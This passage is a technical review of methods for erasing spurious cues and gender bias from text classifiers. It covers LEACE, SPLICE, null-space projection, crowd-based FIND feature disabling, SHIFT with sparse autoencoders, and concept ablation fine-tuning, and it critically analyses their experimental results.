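$\mathbf{x}$ is the feature vector and $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]$ is its average over all texts. $\mathbf{W}$ rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. $\mathbf{P}$ picks out the part that covaries with gender, and $\mathbf{W}^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from $\mathbf{x}$. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other linear edit with the same guarantee changes the features less, measured by average squared distance.

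LEACE solves the problem of identical copies by removing the direction they share, so refitting has nothing to recover. If the network keeps training and rebuilds the cue, recomputing the erasure at intervals can remove it before the final layer uses it linearly, according to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

To calculate the covariance, LEACE needs a gender label for every text it is fitted on, though not for new texts. FIND needs no such labels, so it has an advantage with cues that nobody has thought to annotate, such as the names in 20 Newsgroups. LEACE's guarantee is also exact only on the data used to fit it and doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers, though the second limit hardly matters when the final layer is linear.

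A more serious problem arises when the cue and the task are correlated, which is exactly when a classifier picks up a bias. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that no method can then make a concept linearly undetectable both overall and within each task label while keeping a linear signal for the task. The reason is easy to see with surgeons and nurses. Suppose that a score averages $\mu_S$ for surgeons and $\mu_N$ for nurses, whatever their gender. If a share $\pi_M$ of the men and $\pi_W$ of the women are surgeons, the average scores of men and women differ by

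$$(\pi_M - \pi_W)(\mu_S - \mu_N)$$

LEACE forces this difference to zero. If the shares differ, the difference can be zero only if the score no longer separates the occupations or if men and women in the same occupation get different average scores. For example, if 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, a fair score would leave a gap of $0.6(\mu_S - \mu_N)$, and LEACE would remove that gap as if it were gender information.

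Satisfying LEACE's condition doesn't guarantee a low FPED or FNED, because those metrics compare error rates among people who truly have the same occupation, whereas LEACE equalises averages over everyone. He et al. tested LEACE on images of faces and chest X-rays and found that the attributes it was meant to erase were still detectable among images with the same task label. Their variant equalises the averages within each task label instead. It recovered most of the task performance that LEACE had lost on the X-rays, but it needs labels for both the attribute and the task.

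Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) tried a different way to limit the loss in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*. Their method, SPLICE, removes the same direction as LEACE but adjusts the remaining ones to preserve the features' covariance with the task label. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors from Bias in Bios biographies, using increasingly strong correlations between gender and occupation. At high correlations, SPLICE had better overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE on test data without the correlation.

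They also proved that this advantage disappears if one refits the final layer without a penalty. Any two linear erasers that remove the same directions then lead to identical predictions, because refitting can undo every other difference between them. The same reasoning applies to FIND. After an unpenalised refit, only the choice of disabled features matters, and disabling one of two exact copies has no effect.

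Another weakness of null-space projection is that it relies on a probe, a classifier trained to detect the cue. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe can put weight on task features even when the cue's own features are enough for 100% accuracy. The proof covers classifiers that place the boundary between classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the task features also separate those examples by the cue, using them increases that distance. *Probing the Probes* (2025) also found that linear probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany a concept.

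A tilted probe can make a fair classifier unfair. Suppose that one feature, $m$, is positive for surgeons and negative for nurses, another, $g$, contains only gender, and the classifier reads only $m$. A probe for gender should use the direction of $g$ alone, but this one gives $g$ a weight of 0.8 and $m$ a weight of 0.6. Removing its direction replaces $m$ with

$$m' = m - 0.6\,(0.8g + 0.6m) = 0.64m - 0.48g$$

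The classifier now depends on gender. A male surgeon with $m = 1$ and $g = 2$ gets a score of −0.32 and is classified as a nurse.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed this kind of damage in practice. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the cue, so that the classifiers couldn't learn to use it, and then applied null-space projection. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the cue, accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing whenever the cue and the label were correlated in the data used for the projection. Stopping early didn't solve the problem, because in a synthetic task, when accuracy first began to drop, changing the cue already shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before the projection.

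LEACE doesn't train a probe, but it also can't distinguish gender from occupation if the two are correlated in its data. A person reading a word cloud can use knowledge from outside the dataset to tell them apart.

Kumar and colleagues recommend checking any removal method by applying it to a classifier that doesn't use the cue and seeing whether the classifier starts to use it. FIND could fail this check because of mixed features that cancel out, or because the classifier is refit on biased data. None of the FIND experiments started from a classifier known not to use the cue.

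## Controlled experiments with crowd workers

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested FIND in three experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They first checked whether word clouds let people tell useful features from useless ones. They then used FIND to reduce gender bias and to prepare classifiers for a different kind of text from their training data. Of the 15 studies in this field that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed, only three used crowd workers. Seven used participants selected by the researchers, and four simulated the human.

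For each task, the researchers trained three networks with 30 hidden features each, using a different random seed to set each network's starting weights. Ten workers judged each word cloud, giving 900 answers per task. The researchers debugged each network separately and reported the average and standard deviation of the three scores.

The researchers also tested whether differences were statistically significant, using approximate randomisation. This method takes two classifiers, swaps their predictions at random on the test texts, and counts how often the shuffled versions differ as much as the real ones. They did this 1,000 times and used the usual 5% threshold. A significant result means the difference is probably not an accident of the test texts, but it doesn't show whether other workers would have produced the same improvement.

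### Can workers rank features?

The first experiment used networks trained on only 500 Yelp restaurant reviews or 100 Amazon product reviews. With so few examples, some features would detect something useful and others would only fit chance patterns in the sample. The researchers scored each feature by averaging the workers' answers, then sorted each network's 30 features into a top, middle and bottom ten. On Yelp, one feature in the bottom group scored −0.7, while one in the top group scored the maximum of 2.0, which means all ten workers chose the answer that best fitted its weights.

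The researchers then disabled one or two of these groups and measured macro F1 again. If the workers understood the features, disabling the top ten should lower the score most and disabling the bottom ten should lower it least. The table shows the results, including those for LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word.

| Features disabled | Yelp, convolutional | Amazon, convolutional | Yelp, LSTM | Amazon, LSTM |
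|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Top ten | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
| Bottom ten | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |
| Top and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| Top and bottom | 0.678 | 0.669 | 0.787 | 0.754 |
| Middle and bottom | 0.705 | 0.754 | 0.769 | 0.752 |

In the convolutional networks, the losses follow the workers' ranking on both datasets. A random ranking would put the three groups in the right order one time in six on each dataset, and one time in 36 on both. Every group has ten features, so the number disabled can't explain the pattern. This is fairly good evidence that people can judge these features from word clouds.

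The evidence that crowd workers can improve a classifier this way is much weaker. Disabling the bottom ten features raised macro F1 on Yelp by 0.011, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The macro F1 formula used probably understates the gain, since the plain average of the two class F1 scores rose from 0.712 to 0.742 and accuracy rose from 72.0% to 74.2%. But nearly all of the gain came from positive reviews, where F1 rose from 0.666 to 0.730, and that score was not significantly better than every other version's. The standard deviations may exaggerate the uncertainty, because the same three networks appear before and after the change. Checking this would require the change in each network, which the researchers don't report.

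Two other changes helped far more. An LSTM trained on the same 500 reviews scored 0.799 with nothing disabled. A convolutional network trained on 3,000 clothing reviews for the third experiment scored 0.789 on the same restaurant reviews. Disabling features looks like a poor remedy for a classifier trained on too little data.

On Amazon Products, disabling the bottom ten features lowered macro F1 slightly, from 0.829 to 0.821, so even the features that workers liked least were of some use. They mattered more when the top ten were already off. Disabling them then lowered macro F1 by another 0.075, which is the redundancy described earlier. On Yelp, disabling the bottom ten after the top ten made no difference.

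The researchers did not compare the workers' ranking with one based on the size of the final layer's weights. A feature with larger weights affects predictions more, whatever its word cloud looks like, and a program could produce that ranking without workers. If the two rankings predicted the losses equally well, the experiment would provide weaker evidence about what people understand.

An LSTM feature scored well if workers' answers for the words that raise its value agreed with the weights and they gave the opposite answer for the words that lower it. On Yelp, the results did not follow the ranking. Removing the top ten features lowered performance by 0.001, while removing the middle ten lowered it by 0.014. On Amazon Products, the results followed the ranking, but the top and middle groups differed by only 0.005.

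The researchers blamed the word clouds, but they also noticed a lot of redundancy among the features. This could also be responsible, because it would hide the effect of even a perfect ranking. On Yelp, disabling any two of the three groups (20 of the 30 features) never lowered macro F1 by more than 0.036. So the experiment doesn't show whether people failed to understand the LSTM features or whether individual features hardly mattered.

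### Gender bias in biographies

The second experiment had two tasks, one using surgeon and nurse biographies from Bias in Bios, with 1,278 for testing, and the other on abusive language. In both tasks, the workers' majority vote on each word cloud decided whether its feature stayed on. The table shows the results.

| Task | Who chose the features | Features disabled (average) | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
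|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Nobody (original) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies | Crowd | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies | One annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive language | Nobody (original) | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive language | Crowd | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abusive language | One annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

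With only two groups, FPED and FNED each equal the difference between the error rates for men and women, provided the overall rate lies between the two. An FPED of 0.250 therefore means, roughly, that the original networks mistook female surgeons for nurses 25 percentage points more often than they did male surgeons. The crowd's choices cut this gap to about 16 points. The corresponding gap for nurses, which disadvantaged men, fell from about 34 points to 15. These changes are several times larger than the standard deviations, which were between 0.01 and 0.03.

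The networks' accuracy also fell from 95.1% to 93.5%, which means about 83 mistakes on the test biographies instead of 63. F1 fell for both surgeons and nurses. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from new mistakes about male surgeons and female nurses, whom the original networks had favoured. Error rates for each group would show how much, but the researchers report only the sums.

The mixed features described earlier, which combine gender with occupation, were among those still enabled after the vote. The researchers then had one annotator apply a stricter policy to all the word clouds and disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word, even if they also contained occupational words.

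The annotator disabled 12 features per network, hardly more than the crowd, yet the gaps shrank to 0.118 and 0.085, both significantly smaller than in the original networks and the crowd's versions. Macro F1 was 0.933, almost the same as the crowd's 0.934. Disabling the mixed features therefore caused almost no further loss in macro F1, presumably because other features detected surgery and nursing without the pronouns. Because the annotator and the crowd disabled nearly the same number of features, this comparison is also the best evidence in the experiment that the choice of features matters.

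The researchers devised the stricter policy after seeing which features the crowd kept, and they tested it on the same biographies. Results on a fresh test set would have been more convincing. The policy also requires little human judgement. A program with a list of gendered words could apply it to the phrases in each cloud, and the researchers already had such a list for calculating FPED and FNED.

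A word list works only for a bias that somebody has already named. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues see an advantage in FIND because it could remove several biases at once, including some its users didn't know about. The biography experiment did not test this, because the instructions warned the crowd workers about gender too.

### Gender bias in abuse detection

For the abusive language task, the researchers used the Waseem dataset, which contains tweets labeled as racist, sexist or neither. They merged the first two labels into "abusive" and trained on 10,144 tweets. Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on this dataset tend to classify harmless texts about women as abusive.

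In this experiment, disabling features based on crowd workers' answers made the networks more biased and less accurate. After the researchers disabled 12 features per network, the false positive equality difference (FPED) rose from 0.232 to 0.303, an increase of more than two standard deviations. The false negative equality difference (FNED) hardly changed, and macro F1 fell from 0.783 to 0.770.

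Many of the features responded to phrases that were both gendered and abusive, such as "these girls are terrible". Workers saw only the insults in the word clouds, which anyone would take as a sign of abuse, so the features stayed on. But a filter scores each word position separately, so "these girls are" may be enough to activate it even when the next word is "lovely".

This explains why the bias survived, but not why it grew. The most likely reason is that the final layer was refitted. With 12 features gone, it had to rely on the other 18, including the features that mixed insults with words for women. The crowd may also have switched off features that indicated a tweet was harmless. Abusive tweets share a vocabulary, but harmless ones can be about anything, so the word cloud of a feature that counts towards "not abusive" could easily look as if it might belong to either class. The researchers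 called the result unexpected and did not test these explanations.

They again used one annotator, who followed a policy they called "brutal" and disabled every feature that involved gendered words, even if it also detected abuse. This removed 18 of the 30 features. FPED fell to 0.205 and FNED to 0.184, but each is only about one standard deviation below the original value, and neither is significantly better than both alternatives. Macro F1 fell by four points, mostly because F1 on the abusive class dropped from 0.682 to 0.614.

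The same policy probably worked much better on the biographies because gender is irrelevant to classifying them. In a sexist tweet, a word for women is often necessary but not sufficient for identifying the abuse, so a classifier that cannot use such words will miss some of it.

The researchers also tested the networks on Wikitoxic, a set of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, without training them on it. They used 18,965 comments on which all the annotators had agreed. The crowd's choices increased gender bias here as well. The brutal policy reduced FNED, left FPED close to its original value of 0.052, and lowered macro F1 by one point. This test is weak evidence, though, because the original networks had an F1 of just 0.179 on abusive comments and were nearly useless for detecting abuse on Wikipedia, with or without debugging.

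In their review, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give gender bias in abusive language detection as an example of an obvious problem on which FIND works well. The biographies would have been a better example, because FIND as designed, with crowd workers voting on word clouds, failed on abusive language.

### Newsgroup posts and product reviews

In the third experiment, the researchers trained networks to tell posts on atheism from posts on Christianity, using 863 posts from 20 Newsgroups. They then tested the networks on 717 other posts and on the Religion dataset, 1,819 web pages about the same two subjects. On average, the workers' votes disabled 14.33 features per network, or nearly half.

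| Trained on | Tested on | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 Newsgroups | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Religion web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Amazon clothing | Amazon clothing | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Amazon clothing | Amazon music | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Amazon clothing | Amazon, mixed products | 0.793 | 0.797 |

The fall on newsgroup posts is expected if FIND works as intended, because the names of prolific posters recur there and help with classification. On the web pages, where those names don't help, macro F1 rose by 0.068, and the standard deviation of the original score was 0.01. Most of the improvement was on pages about atheism, where F1 rose by about 0.15 from 0.567.

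Refitting probably contributed more to this improvement than switching off the features did. Switching off a feature that detects "Keith" changes little on a web page that never mentions Keith. But in the original training, names had been enough to identify many of the atheist posts, so the model relied less on words such as "atheists" and "science". Once the name features were off, refitting could give these words more weight. That would also explain why classification improved most on the pages about atheism, since the names had been evidence for that class.

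Of the FIND results, this one comes closest to showing that people can catch a problem without knowing about it in advance. Workers only had to recognize that a word cloud of first names suggests neither Christianity nor atheism; they didn't need to know who had posted what.

The other task was to sort reviews into positive and negative. The researchers trained the networks on 3,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry, then tested them on reviews of music, mixed products and restaurants. Based on the workers' answers, six features per network were disabled, far fewer than in the newsgroup task. This fits the researchers' view that clothing reviews contain no obvious artifacts.

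One of the disabled features responded strongly to the pattern "my ... year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this". In clothing reviews, the pattern often appears alongside praise. It is a spurious cue that people are unlikely to think of annotating. A child's age has no bearing on whether the parent liked the product, but parents apparently mention it more often when they did.

Disabling such features helped only a little. Macro F1 rose by a statistically significant 0.006 on music reviews and 0.004 on mixed products, and the average over all three new kinds of review rose too. However, the mixed set has 100,000 reviews, so even a tiny difference can be significant. Accuracy on that set rose from 79.2% to 79.7%, or 500 more correct answers. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues explain that most of the features were relevant, so the original networks already got most reviews right.

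### Missing controls

The experiments on bias and dataset shift have no control in which the researchers disabled the same number of features at random, so some of the benefit may have come from making the networks smaller. Two results are evidence against this. On the biographies, the annotator did much better than the crowd with almost the same number of features disabled, and on the Waseem tweets, disabling 12 features increased the bias. The newsgroup task has no such comparison. Random disabling would remove names and relevant words in about equal proportion, so it seems unlikely to produce a gain of 0.068, but the researchers could easily have checked this, since it takes no workers.

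The researchers also did not separate the effect of disabling features from the effect of refitting. They could have tested each network with the features disabled but its old weights kept, and again after refitting with nothing disabled. The first test would show whether refitting helped on the web pages, as suggested above, and whether it caused the increase in bias on the Waseem tweets.

Every table compares FIND only with the original network or with another choice of features in the same network. The researchers mention several other remedies, such as adding copies of the training texts with the genders swapped, but tested none of them. A developer therefore can't tell from the results whether collecting 900 answers from crowd workers is a better use of resources than changing the training data.

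Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that the quality of crowd answers varies, and they list some precautions: requiring qualifications, training the workers, asking obvious questions to catch people who aren't paying attention, and collecting several answers to each question. The FIND experiments relied on the last of these. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues do not report how often the ten workers agreed, so readers can't tell a feature that all ten rejected from one that narrowly lost the vote. They also never ran the biography task without the warning about gendered words, so the effect of that warning is unknown.

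The networks were small even for 2020. Lertvittayakumjorn calls them "simple deep text classifiers" in *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration* (2021), a doctoral thesis that includes this research. The method struggled with the LSTMs even though they too had only 30 features.

### Replication and later use

There appears to be no independent replication of FIND as of late 2026. One would not be difficult, because Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni published their code, data and word clouds, and offer the original trained networks on request. Anyone could add the missing random control to the same networks. They planned versions for LSTMs and possibly for newer networks like BERT. But in August 2023, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, showed no changes to the code since 16 November 2020, the month they presented the method.

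Other researchers have taken up FIND's idea more than its method, and neither of two 2022 papers that discuss it repeats the experiments. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* names FIND as the closest earlier research. Like FIND, it combines explanations of many predictions into a picture of the whole model, but it lets people trace a problem to individual examples, whereas FIND only disables features globally. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, an overview of the field, classes FIND as a hard constraint on the prediction because the model cannot use a feature after a person rejects it.

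*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* is the most similar later study with human participants, but it used images. Six computer science graduate students each marked the spurious concepts in four models, which covered two image datasets and two ways of learning concepts. As in FIND, people judged parts of the model, but these volunteers had technical training and were a very different group from the workers who judged FIND's word clouds.

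Some recent research tries to do without human judges. Ravuru and Srivastava regard the need for a person to identify spurious cues as a weakness of earlier methods. Their program generates possible cues as rules that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a certain word, and keeps those that pass statistical tests. After confirming that the classifier depends on a cue, the program uses the rule to group the training examples and retrains the final layer using those groups instead of human annotations.

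## Experiments in which a researcher judges sparse features

A person using FIND can only keep or discard a whole hidden feature, so they can't remove gender from a feature that also detects an occupation. Researchers have since tried to solve this problem with sparse autoencoders, networks that split the activity inside a trained model into many narrower features. A person can then disable the features that respond to gender and keep those that respond to occupation. In the main experiments of this kind, the researchers judged the features instead of asking crowd workers to do it.

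### Splitting mixed features

At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, $\mathbf{x}$. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{v}_1 + f_2\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{e}$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction of length 1, and $f_i$, which can't be negative, is the amount of that direction in $\mathbf{x}$. Researchers call these new features latents. The constant $\mathbf{b}$ is the same for every token, and $\mathbf{e}$ is the error, the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

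The autoencoder learns from ordinary text, without labels. If $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the sum without the error, training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes latent activity, which keeps most latents at zero for any given token.

The earlier pair of mixed features, $a + g$ and $a - g$, shows how this penalty can separate surgery from gender. Suppose that a biography has surgical content $a = 3$ and no gendered words, so both features equal 3. The penalty for representing it is 3 + 3 = 6 with the original features but only $3\sqrt{2}$, or about 4.24, with a single latent pointing along $(1, 1)$, so training favours a latent for surgery. It likewise favours a latent for words about women, pointing along $(-1, 1)$. A female surgeon's biography with $a = 3$ and $g =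 -1$ has feature values of 2 and 4. Disabling either original feature can't remove only the gendered part, but disabling the latent for women changes the values to 3 and 3, which surgical content alone would produce.

The penalty doesn't guarantee a clean separation, though. Representing this female surgeon with a single latent pointing along $(2, 4)$ would incur a penalty of 4.47, compared with 5.66 for the two separate latents together. An autoencoder that often encounters a combination of features may therefore learn a single latent that mixes them again.

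In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. Each autoencoder turns 512 numbers into 32,768 latents and was trained on about two billion tokens. At the layer their classifier reads, an average of 61 latents were active per token. The autoencoders reproduced 83% to 99% of the variance in the model's activity, depending on the layer. Human raters found the latents much easier to interpret than neurons, the individual numbers in $\mathbf{x}$.

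### How SHIFT works

Marks and colleagues used these latents in a method they call Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming, or SHIFT. It resembles FIND but adds a step at the start, in which a program identifies the few latents that matter. Their classifier depends on 16 autoencoders with 524,288 latents in total, too many for anyone to inspect.

The program estimates how much each latent contributes to the classifier's success. Let $m$ be the classifier's loss on a text, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. A latent's indirect effect is the change in the loss from setting that latent to zero:

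$$\mathrm{IE}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x)$$

Calculating this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every latent and every text. A gradient gives a much cheaper estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_i = -f_i \, \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

The derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the latent changes, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all the latents. The estimate assumes that this rate stays constant as the latent falls to zero.

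That assumption can fail badly. Suppose the loss depends on one latent as $\log(1 + e^{-f})$, and the latent's value is 4. Setting it to zero raises the loss from 0.018 to 0.693, so the true effect is 0.675. The gradient estimate is only 0.072, because the classifier is already so confident that a small change in the latent barely affects the loss. Marks and colleagues found that the simple estimate was too low in some of the earliest layers, so they averaged the derivative over ten values between zero and the latent's actual value. In the example this gives 0.775, much closer to the true effect.

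The program adds up each latent's effects over all the tokens in a text, averages the totals over the training texts and keeps the latents whose average is above a threshold. For each of these, a person looks at a page showing the passages in which the latent is most active and the words it makes the model more likely to produce next. The passages come from a large general collection of text, so the person doesn't have to read the classifier's training data. That could make SHIFT more suitable than FIND for medical records, since FIND's word clouds contain phrases from the training texts.

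Disabling a set $S$ of latents subtracts their contributions from the model's activity:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

The error term stays in place, which limits the damage to the model but also preserves any trace of the cue that the autoencoder failed to capture. As an optional last step, the person refits the final layer on the original training data.

### Male professors and female nurses

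Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on an extreme case using biographies from Bias in Bios. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier averaged Pythia-70M's second-to-last-layer activations over all the tokens in a biography and passed the result to a final layer. The researchers trained only this final layer and kept the language model fixed.

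The program selected 67 latents, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to the task. Many of the 67 detected gendered pronouns or names. One rejected latent responded to words about women in women's biographies and made the model more likely to produce "husband" and "née". The researchers kept one that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

The 2025 version of Marks and colleagues' paper adds the same test on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, where they judged 43 of 46 latents irrelevant. In the table, gender accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's gender if "professor" counts as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50%.

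| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents disabled | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with refitting | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
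| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Latent skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Oracle (balanced training data) | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

Because the four test groups are the same size, the accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and on people who break it can be calculated from the profession and gender accuracies. The original Pythia classifier got the profession right for about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and refitting, the figures were about 95% and 91%.

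Refitting did not bring the bias back, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data. On Pythia, gender accuracy fell slightly further, from 54.0% to 52.0%. This is the favourable case from the earlier discussion of redundancy, where people have disabled most copies of the cue. On Gemma, disabling the latents had damaged the classifier, and refitting repaired it.

Marks and colleagues also tried to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron seemed to respond to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token containing capitals or numbers. They could not tell whether such a neuron would help to detect profession or gender. Instead of judging neurons by hand, they had a program use the balanced data to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy and replace each one's value with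 its average. This method, called the neuron skyline, should have had an advantage over SHIFT, which never uses balanced data, but it did much worse. The neurons most responsible for gender were also useful for recognising professions, an example of the problem of mixed features.

Comparing the effects of disabling equal numbers of neurons and latents isn't entirely fair. In a separate test of how Pythia matches verbs to their subjects, fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Disabling 55 neurons would not remove a cue spread over that many. The disabling experiment shows that latents are more convenient for a person to work with, but disabling more neurons might have removed more of the bias.

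The experiment also provides little evidence about human judgement, because a program had already narrowed the choice to a small set of influential latents before anyone looked at them. The researchers compared their choices with a latent skyline, in which a program used the balanced data to pick the 55 latents with the greatest effect on gender accuracy. The two selections did about equally well on Pythia, but both consisted of 55 latents from the same 67, so they shared at least 43. On Gemma, any two selections of 43 from 46 share at least 40.

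Disabling random latents, a control that FIND lacked, had almost no effect, which rules out the possibility that any small disturbance would have worked. But most latents are inactive on most texts, so a random selection from all of them was unlikely to do much. A harder test would be to disable all 67 influential latents and refit. If that worked as well as SHIFT, the judging would have added nothing. The researchers also built the gender bias into the data, so they knew what to look for when they judged the latents.

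Concept bottleneck probing is a simpler method that also works without balanced data. Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and let the final layer use only the similarity between each biography and each keyword. On Pythia this did worse than SHIFT. On Gemma its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 50.0% for SHIFT without refitting, but SHIFT did better once refitted. A developer who can list the relevant evidence may get most of the benefit without inspecting any latents.

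### Deleting the words instead

Some of the latents in the Pythia test came from the embedding layer, where the model first converts tokens into numbers. There, each token has the same numbers wherever it appears, so a latent can respond only to particular tokens, not to their context. Disabling a latent that responds to "she" is therefore much like deleting the word.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, measured how much these latents contributed. Their version of the classifier was 59% accurate before any latents were disabled. Disabling latents at the embedding layer alone raised accuracy to 86%, almost as high as the 88% reached by disabling latents at every location. Disabling only those in the later layers raised it to 84%.

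A 2025 reanalysis found the same pattern with the original 55 latents and compared SHIFT with a much simpler remedy: deleting pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, then training a new classifier on the same set of male professors' and female nurses' biographies. This remedy requires no autoencoder and no inspection of the model.

| Method | Layer the classifier reads | Profession | Worst group |
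|---|---|---|---|
| 55 latents disabled | 4 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Only the 10 embedding latents disabled | 4 | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Only the other 45 disabled | 4 | 84 | 58.5 |
| 55 latents disabled, then refitting | 4 | 93.1 | 89.0 |
| Gendered words deleted | 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Gendered words deleted | 4 | 86.5 | not reported |

Switching off the ten embedding latents helped more than switching off the other 45 together, especially for the worst group. Deleting words matched the best SHIFT result, but only when the classifier read an earlier layer. At layer 4, which SHIFT used, deletion reached 86.5%, so SHIFT with refitting is clearly better when both methods use the same layer. This advantage matters little in practice, since a developer can use whichever layer works best.

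The task hardly requires a language model. In a different model, a classifier that used only the embedding layer was 92.7% accurate after the gendered words were deleted. A classifier trained on balanced biographies, with those words left in, reached 89% at the same layer. Professors and nurses are easy to tell apart once "she" and "he" are removed, because they describe their work so differently. Deleting words worked less well in the original Bias in Bios experiments, which covered 28 occupations.

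Marks agreed with the main criticism, that word deletion can match SHIFT on this task, but distinguished whether SHIFT works as intended from whether it beats simpler methods. SHIFT could have failed if disabling latents had left enough gender information for the classifier to relearn the bias, but it did not fail. It also did not beat simpler methods on this task, and Marks thought people often underrate the importance of that comparison.

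If SHIFT succeeded here only because disabling the latents amounted to deleting gendered words, it might fail wherever word deletion fails. Marks therefore found it shaky to defend SHIFT by arguing that word deletion will fail on harder tasks while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on them. The results without embedding latents are some evidence that SHIFT does more than delete words, though Marks called this evidence very weak. The Gemma experiment used no embedding latents and still reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% after refitting. Karvonen and colleagues also got 90% on Pythia with a single autoencoder of a newer type at layer 4. But a latent in a later layer may still do little more than record that a pronoun occurred.

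Marks pointed out that SHIFT can expose a cue nobody had noticed, whereas people can only delete words they already know to be cues. The biography experiment doesn't test this advantage, because the researchers already knew about the gender bias. FIND's newsgroup experiment is better evidence for it.

Two other findings make the professor and nurse task a doubtful benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues found that a classifier's initial bias depends on training details. With one setting, their Gemma classifier had a gender accuracy below 55%, so there was almost no bias to remove. The results also depend on the autoencoder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, against 76.0% with general ones. However, a program used balanced data to choose the latents for the specialised version, so better autoencoders may not account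 for the whole difference.

A task whose cue is more than a handful of words would be more informative. Marks suggested Amazon reviews. Karvonen and colleagues had already used an automated version of SHIFT on these reviews to separate a product's category from the reviewer's opinion of it, but they did not compare the results with word deletion.

### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT leaves the language model fixed and changes only what reaches the final layer. Developers often fine-tune the whole model, continuing to train all or many of its weights on their own examples. The model can then learn a spurious cue in its earlier layers. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026) addresses this with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, or CAFT.

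CAFT removes unwanted concepts throughout fine-tuning. The researchers first find directions in the model's activity that seem to represent these concepts. Whenever the model processes a training example, they remove those directions with a projection:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \sum_j (\mathbf{u}_j \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}_j$$

The $\mathbf{u}_j$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the unwanted directions. The later layers receive only $\mathbf{x}'$, so the model can't reduce the training loss by using the removed directions and has to fit the examples another way.

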